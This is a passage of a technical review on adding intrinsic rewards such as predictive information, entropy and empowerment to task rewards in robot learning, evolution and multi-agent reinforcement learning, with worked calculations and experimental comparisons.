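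| Height of the walls | Rounds needed without predictive information | Rounds needed with a weight of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The learning method explains why the trap benefited and the walking task did not. In each round, the method shifts the controller's parameters by a random amount $\epsilon$, tries the result, and also tries the opposite shift, $-\epsilon$. If the two trials earn $r^+$ and $r^-$, and $m$ is the highest reward so far, each parameter then changes by

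$$\Delta\mu_i = \frac{\alpha\,\epsilon_i\,(r^+-r^-)}{2m-r^+-r^-},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Inside the trap both trials earn nothing, so $r^+-r^-$ is zero and the robot learns nothing from them. Adding predictive information makes the two totals differ. The parameters then move towards more active legs, and sooner or later active legs carry the robot over the wall. In the walking task, the two trials nearly always cover different distances, so the robot already has a signal to follow.

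On this account, the robot needs variety but may not need regularity. Zahedi and colleagues tested this by replacing predictive information with the entropy of the sensor readings, which rewards only variety. In the trap, entropy worked about as well as predictive information. On the cart, it worked better, and every weight they tried improved both learning speed and final performance. They point out that the pole's current angle almost determines the next one, so the controller had no further regularities to find. They speculate that predictive information's penalty for unpredictable readings only reduced exploration.

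The experiments therefore support the claim that adding an intrinsic measure increases speed when task rewards are rare. They give little support to the original idea that the robot first discovers regularities and then exploits them, because a measure that ignores regularity has the same effect.

### Performing better in the end

In the trap, the robots with an intrinsic term ended up level with the others or behind them, whichever term they used. Zahedi and colleagues had kept the weight constant, and a simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what this can cost. Let $x$ be a single parameter of the controller, and suppose that the task reward close to its best value is

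$$R(x) = R^* - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2.$$

If the intrinsic measure increases with slope $g$ at $x=0$ and has weight $\lambda$, the sum is largest at $x=\lambda g/k$ instead of at zero. The task reward there is lower than its best value by

$$\frac{\lambda^2g^2}{2k}.$$

Halving the weight cuts this loss to a quarter. The loss is zero if $g$ is zero, which happens when the best behaviour for the task is also the best for the intrinsic measure. The intrinsic term doesn't reduce the task reward early in learning, when the robot earns none anyway, but it keeps moving the controller away from the solution once the robot has solved the task.

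Adding entropy to the task reward improved the final average on the cart, even though balancing a pole should be an especially bad case for entropy, because a pole that stays upright has almost none. The average probably reflects both how many runs find the solution and how good each solution is. Runs that never balance the pole stay near zero, so an entropy term that helps more runs succeed can raise the average even if it makes each solution slightly worse.

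In a follow-up, two members of the team reported a clearer improvement. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, trained Svenja, a simulated robot modelled on an ant, to walk forwards. Svenja has 24 motorised degrees of freedom, and its six legs differ in length, weight and strength. They multiplied the two rewards instead of adding them:

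$$r = r_{\text{task}}^{\,x}\; r_{\text{info}}^{\,1-x}.$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the distance covered in one step and $r_{\text{info}}$ is the average predictive information of the individual sensors. Montúfar and colleagues scaled both to about the same maximum and squared the product, which exaggerates the difference between good and bad steps.

The experiment used five values of $x$, with 30 training runs for each. Robots trained with $x=0.75$ walked fastest, as measured by the best run, the average and the median. With $x=1$, which leaves only the task reward, some runs found good gaits quickly, but more than half made no significant progress. With $x=0.5$, the robots improved later and were still improving when training stopped. Lower values did not produce fast walking.

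Montúfar and colleagues think the gain arises because multiplying by the information term smooths out local optima, which are gaits that any small change makes slower even though much faster gaits exist. In their view, the multiplication also keeps the gaits that are best by both measures. Speed and predictive information had a correlation of 0.79 in their data, which fits this explanation. In the calculation above, this corresponds to a task whose good solutions also score well on the intrinsic measure.

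The multiplication, which Zahedi and colleagues had suggested trying, may not explain the improvement, because the supplement to the 2016 paper reports similar results from a run with an ordinary weighted sum. The robot, the learning method and the type of controller had also changed. The new method adjusted the controller continually as the robot walked, and the controller chose its actions partly at random. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes, so it is unclear which of them made the difference.

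The advantage of multiplying the task reward by the intrinsic measure is that a robot gets no reward for standing still and waving its legs in a regular pattern, whereas a weighted sum still rewards the waving. But the product also removes the benefit seen in the trap, because a task reward of zero cancels the intrinsic measure. A product therefore suits tasks like walking, where most attempts get some task reward.

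A product does not prevent the final loss either. Suppose one gait scores 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for information, and another scores 0.8 for both. With $x=0.75$, the product is 0.73 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so the robot prefers the slower gait. A weighted sum with the same weights makes the same choice. Montúfar and colleagues stopped every run after a fixed amount of computation, so their results show better performance at that point, but not what the runs would have reached in the end.

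### Adding information to evolutionary fitness

Artificial evolution faces a similar problem with local optima. In *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015) evolved small networks of on-off neurons to control an agent at the bottom of a 20 by 20 grid. The agent must catch small blocks and avoid large ones as they fall diagonally. It has to remember where a block was to tell which way the block is moving. In earlier work, only about one population in ten found the best solution, and most of the others got stuck at around 80% of the maximum.

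They calculated fitness as

$$\omega = 1.1^{\alpha}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa_{\max}}+1\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of blocks out of 80 that the agent handles correctly and $\kappa$ is one of eight measures of its network. The added 1 keeps the fitness above zero when the measure is zero. At most, the measure can double an agent's fitness, which is worth as much as handling about seven more blocks correctly.

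The argument for the extra factor is that it can preserve mutations that do not yet affect behaviour. For example, a mutation might let a network combine information from two sensors before anything in the network uses the result. This mutation does not change the task reward, so the population can easily lose it by chance. If the measure rewards the mutation, it can stay in the population until a later mutation uses the combined information.

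One of the eight measures was a simplified version of integrated information, which is how much a whole network's state tells about its next state beyond what the separate neurons tell about their own. If $X^{(i)}_t$ is the state of neuron $i$ and $X_t$ is the state of the whole network, the measure is

$$\Phi = \sum_i H\big(X^{(i)}_t\,\big|\,X^{(i)}_{t+1}\big) - H(X_t\,|\,X_{t+1}).$$

Two neurons that each keep their own random value have a score of zero. If they swap values at every step, neither neuron's next state gives any information about its own previous state, but the two next states together determine both previous states, so the score is 2 bits.

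Schossau and colleagues ran 128 populations per setting for 10,000 generations. Rewarding integrated information alongside task performance sped up evolution and raised average final performance. So did rewarding a measure of how much the network's internal state reveals about the world beyond what its sensors show. But calculating this second measure requires knowing the true state of the world, so it would not count as intrinsic under Zahedi and colleagues' definition.

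Schossau and colleagues tested two versions of predictive information, one between successive sensor readings and the other between a sensor reading and the next action. Both reduced the number of agents that performed perfectly, including in a second task where networks had to generate sequences that look random. This is probably because one-step predictive information favours agents that react directly to what they sense, whereas both tasks need memory. Schossau and colleagues suggest that a longer delay between the two readings might work better.

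The benefit of the other measures may also have little to do with information. In the block task, the two most effective additions were rewarding a longer genome, which leaves room for a larger network, and rewarding sparse connections. But rewarding sparse connections made the random-sequence task harder. An engineer would have to know something about the task to choose a good measure, and a universal measure should make that knowledge unnecessary.

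RoboCup 2019, an international robot football competition, seemed to provide a test of thermodynamic efficiency. A team of software players called Fractals2019 won the two-dimensional simulation league. Prokopenko and Wang (2019), in *Fractals2019*, describe how they tuned the team's tactics by playing thousands of simulated matches. Before the tournament, they had set out a plan to evolve settings such as running effort, pressing and risk-taking to maximise thermodynamic efficiency as well as match results. They conjectured that tactics near a critical point would be the most complex and therefore the hardest to play against.

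However, the optimisation they reported after the win used goal difference. It assigned ten types of player to positions in a team built on their published code. A first search cut the average losing margin against the 2018 champions from 4.2 goals to 3.1. It also recorded rules about which players should get the fastest types. A second search followed these rules and cut the margin to just under 3 goals.

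The second search used simulated annealing, whose mathematics comes from thermodynamics. It accepts a change that worsens the result by $\delta$ with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$, and gradually lowers the "temperature" $T$. But it does not measure order per unit of work. Prokopenko and Wang mention thermodynamic efficiency only as one possible objective for the method. Fractals2019 won 16 of its 22 games, but we can't tell from this record or the tuning results whether maximising efficiency helps a team.

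### Coping with damage and rough ground

The evidence usually cited for more robust behaviour comes from a snake-like robot without legs, wheels or sensors. In *Evolving Spatiotemporal Coordination in a Modular Robotic System*, Prokopenko, Gerasimov and Tanev (2006) evolved its movements for excess entropy, another name for predictive information. They calculated a generalised form of it from the angles of all the joints over time, to capture coordination along the body as well as regularity in time. This measure was the entire fitness function, and speed played no part in selection, although Zahedi and colleagues and Montúfar and colleagues later described the measure as part of the fitness function.

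The evolved snake crossed ground with obstacles three times its body height and got through a corridor only twice its body width. It could still move at half its normal speed when every third segment had failed. Prokopenko and colleagues found that some well-coordinated snakes were slower than snakes evolved for speed, which they describe as trading some speed for resilience. They also point out that a snake trapped among obstacles may need highly coordinated movements while hardly moving forwards, which a reward for speed would discourage.

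This is a reasonable argument, but Prokopenko and colleagues did not make the necessary comparison with a snake evolved for speed on the same obstacles. They cite earlier work by Ivan Tanev and others in which snakes evolved for speed adapted to difficult terrain and partial damage. Some of the resilience may therefore come from the body and the sideways gait that suits it.

Montúfar and colleagues also occasionally disturbed Svenja's movements during training, much as a gust of wind would. Robots trained on speed alone sometimes lost much of their performance abruptly, while those trained with $x=0.75$ improved more smoothly. The researchers take the sharp drops as a sign that the learned gaits were not robust. But an unlucky update of the controller could also cause a drop during training, and they report no separate test of finished gaits.

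### Groups of learning agents

In a group, each agent's best action depends on what the others are about to do. For example, three agents that must cover three targets do badly if they all head for the nearest one. *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore rewards each agent for being easy to predict. The name stands for "expectation alignment", and the method is inspired by animal groups whose members coordinate by anticipating their neighbours.

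Each agent learns a model $f$ that predicts the next observation from the current observation $o$ and action $a$. The intrinsic reward of agent $i$ is

$$r_{\text{in}} = -\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\big\|o' - f(o,a)\big\|,$$

where $N$ is the set of agents in its view, including itself, and $o'$ is what happens next. For each neighbour $j$, the calculation uses only the part of $j$'s observation that agent $i$ can see. Agent $i$ cannot read its neighbours' models, so it uses its own in their place. The total reward is the task reward plus $\beta r_{\text{in}}$. In games with opponents, a second version reverses the sign and rewards agents for surprising the other side.

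This reward is a prediction error, not an amount in bits. Like predictive information, it penalises unpredictability, but does not reward variety. An agent that never moved would probably be very predictable, so the task reward has to keep the agents active.

Ma and colleagues compared it with the task reward alone and with curiosity rewards, which are larger when agents predict their observations badly. They trained each version five times. The table gives the average task reward and its standard error for the best version of each type.

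| Task | Task reward only | With curiosity | With expectation alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering targets | 139 ± 14 | 134 ± 8 | 156 ± 5 |
| Covering targets, agents of unequal size and speed | 284 ± 13 | 286 ± 10 | 312 ± 11 |
| Hiding a target from an opponent | 94 ± 9 | 85 ± 12 | 102 ± 6 |
| Escaping from predators | −4.7 ± 2.4 | −3.6 ± 1.8 | −2.5 ± 1.7 |
| Keeping opponents off a target | 4.6 ± 3.3 | 11.9 ± 2.9 | 19.5 ± 5.1 |
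| Football, three attackers | 0.020 ± 0.001 | 0.024 ± 0.004 | 0.025 ± 0.001 |

Expectation alignment has the highest average in every row, but in four of the six tasks its lead over the task reward alone is less than twice the standard error of the difference. The best version also changes from task to task. Agents that aligned only with their own expectations did best at covering targets, but they scored 70 in the hiding task, compared with 94 for agents with no intrinsic reward. An engineer who had to pick one version in advance could therefore expect lower scores than those in the last column.

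Expectation alignment mostly kept its advantage when Ma and colleagues added more agents. With six agents of unequal size and speed, however, it scored 647, while curiosity scored 703. The researchers suspect that a large mixed group is too hard to predict. When they added noise to the predictions in a separate test, performance tended to fall as the model became less accurate.

When placed with partners from other training runs, agents trained with expectation alignment also did better on average than agents trained on the task reward alone. This is better evidence of robustness than the snake provides, because both kinds of agent faced the same new condition.

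Ma and colleagues think alignment beat curiosity because these tasks require little exploration. They suggest that in a search and rescue mission, curiosity would help with the search and predictability with the rescue. The two rewards have opposite signs, so the same group might need to switch between them. Ma and colleagues leave open how the group would decide when to switch.

More recent work has focused on exploration. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) uses curiosity, but measures surprise in the concepts that agents learn to use rather than in raw observations. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) addresses the problem that several curious agents may all explore the same place. To isolate each agent's contribution, it compares the likelihood of what the agent observed with that of a counterfactual observation. In simulations where the team rarely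 earned reward, the agents learned faster and searched in a more targeted way.

This matches the trap, where an intrinsic measure could help most when rewards were rare. But the added terms in this recent work are mostly novelty and prediction error, not predictive information, empowerment or thermodynamic efficiency. Belikov proposes experiments in which each member of a network has its own intrinsic reward, but has not yet run them.

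### Setting the weight and letting it fade

All of these methods require deciding how much the intrinsic term should count. A weighted sum is still a common way to combine the rewards, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually fix the weight by hand, although it can strongly affect learning and the best value may depend on the task, the stage of training and the agent's current state. For groups of agents, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) describes the added rewards in many mutual-information methods as brittle to tune.

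A multi-agent experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combined a task reward with two intrinsic rewards, one that was learned and depended on the task and one for novelty. A search over weights that summed to 1 selected 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495, so one of the three rewards hardly counted.

Tuning the weight can also use up the time that the intrinsic term saves. With walls of 0.2 metres, the robot needed 1,000 rounds instead of 5,000, but trying five weights for 1,000 rounds each would cancel that saving. The intrinsic term saves time overall only if a weight carries over from one task to the next. Some evidence suggests that it can. Zahedi and colleagues found that a weight of about 1% worked on both the cart and the trap. Ma and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 divided by the number of values in an agent's observation, and found that this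 worked across their tasks.

Reducing the weight over time is the obvious remedy for the final loss. Zahedi and colleagues had at first rejected it, because a drive that fades away contradicts the idea of an agent that goes on learning by itself for ever. Their results changed their minds. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) uses such a schedule in a game that opponents play over $K$ matches. Agents receive an extra reward for reducing their uncertainty about hidden features of the game, and in match $k$ this reward has the weight

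$$\beta(k) = \beta_{\max} - \frac{k-1}{K-1}\,(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min}).$$

The agents thus explore in the early matches and use what they have learned in the later ones.

A fixed schedule works well only if its length suits the task. Dropping the weight to zero after 500 rounds would have been late enough for a robot behind 0.1-metre walls, which needed 350 rounds, but too early for one behind 0.2-metre walls, which needed 1,000. A rule that reduced the weight only once task rewards began to arrive would avoid this problem, but it would lose some of the simplicity that made the weighted sum attractive.

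Another solution is to keep the two rewards separate. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, argue that mixing them makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions earned the reward. Their method uses several intrinsic rewards to help determine how a single agent's policy changes, but it optimises only the task reward. It learned from fewer trials and performed better than the alternatives they tested. If this result holds in other settings, an agent could learn faster at first without performing worse in the end, because it would never be trying to maximise the intrinsic rewards.

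### What an intrinsic reward can overlook

Even with an ideal weight, the intrinsic term might lead the agent to explore the wrong things. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show this with an imaginary machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent switches the machine on, it must choose between two permanent modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then the display goes dark. Play mode doesn't reveal this, but the display keeps responding to the buttons.

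In play mode the agent's empowerment is 1 bit whenever it can affect the next display, which is every other step, so the average is half a bit. In inspection mode its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximises its average empowerment therefore never inspects the machine. An agent rewarded for surprising observations also never inspects it, because part of the display is random and so stays surprising.

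The choice matters if a later task depends on whether the alarm will ring. The agent that inspected the machine knows whether it will, but the agent that played with the display can only wait, and no amount of silence rules out a later alarm.

Viteri and colleagues also identify rewards that avoid the problem. One is the total information an agent gains about which possible world it is in, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and later gains count as much as early ones. Unlike predictive information and empowerment, this reward favors learning about the world rather than regularity or control.

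Their proofs concern agents that maximise only an intrinsic reward, whereas the robots in the trap also had a task reward. But the task reward is zero until a robot first gets over the wall, so until then only the intrinsic reward guides it. Intrinsic terms have helped most when task rewards are rare, which is also when a poorly chosen term could do the most harm.
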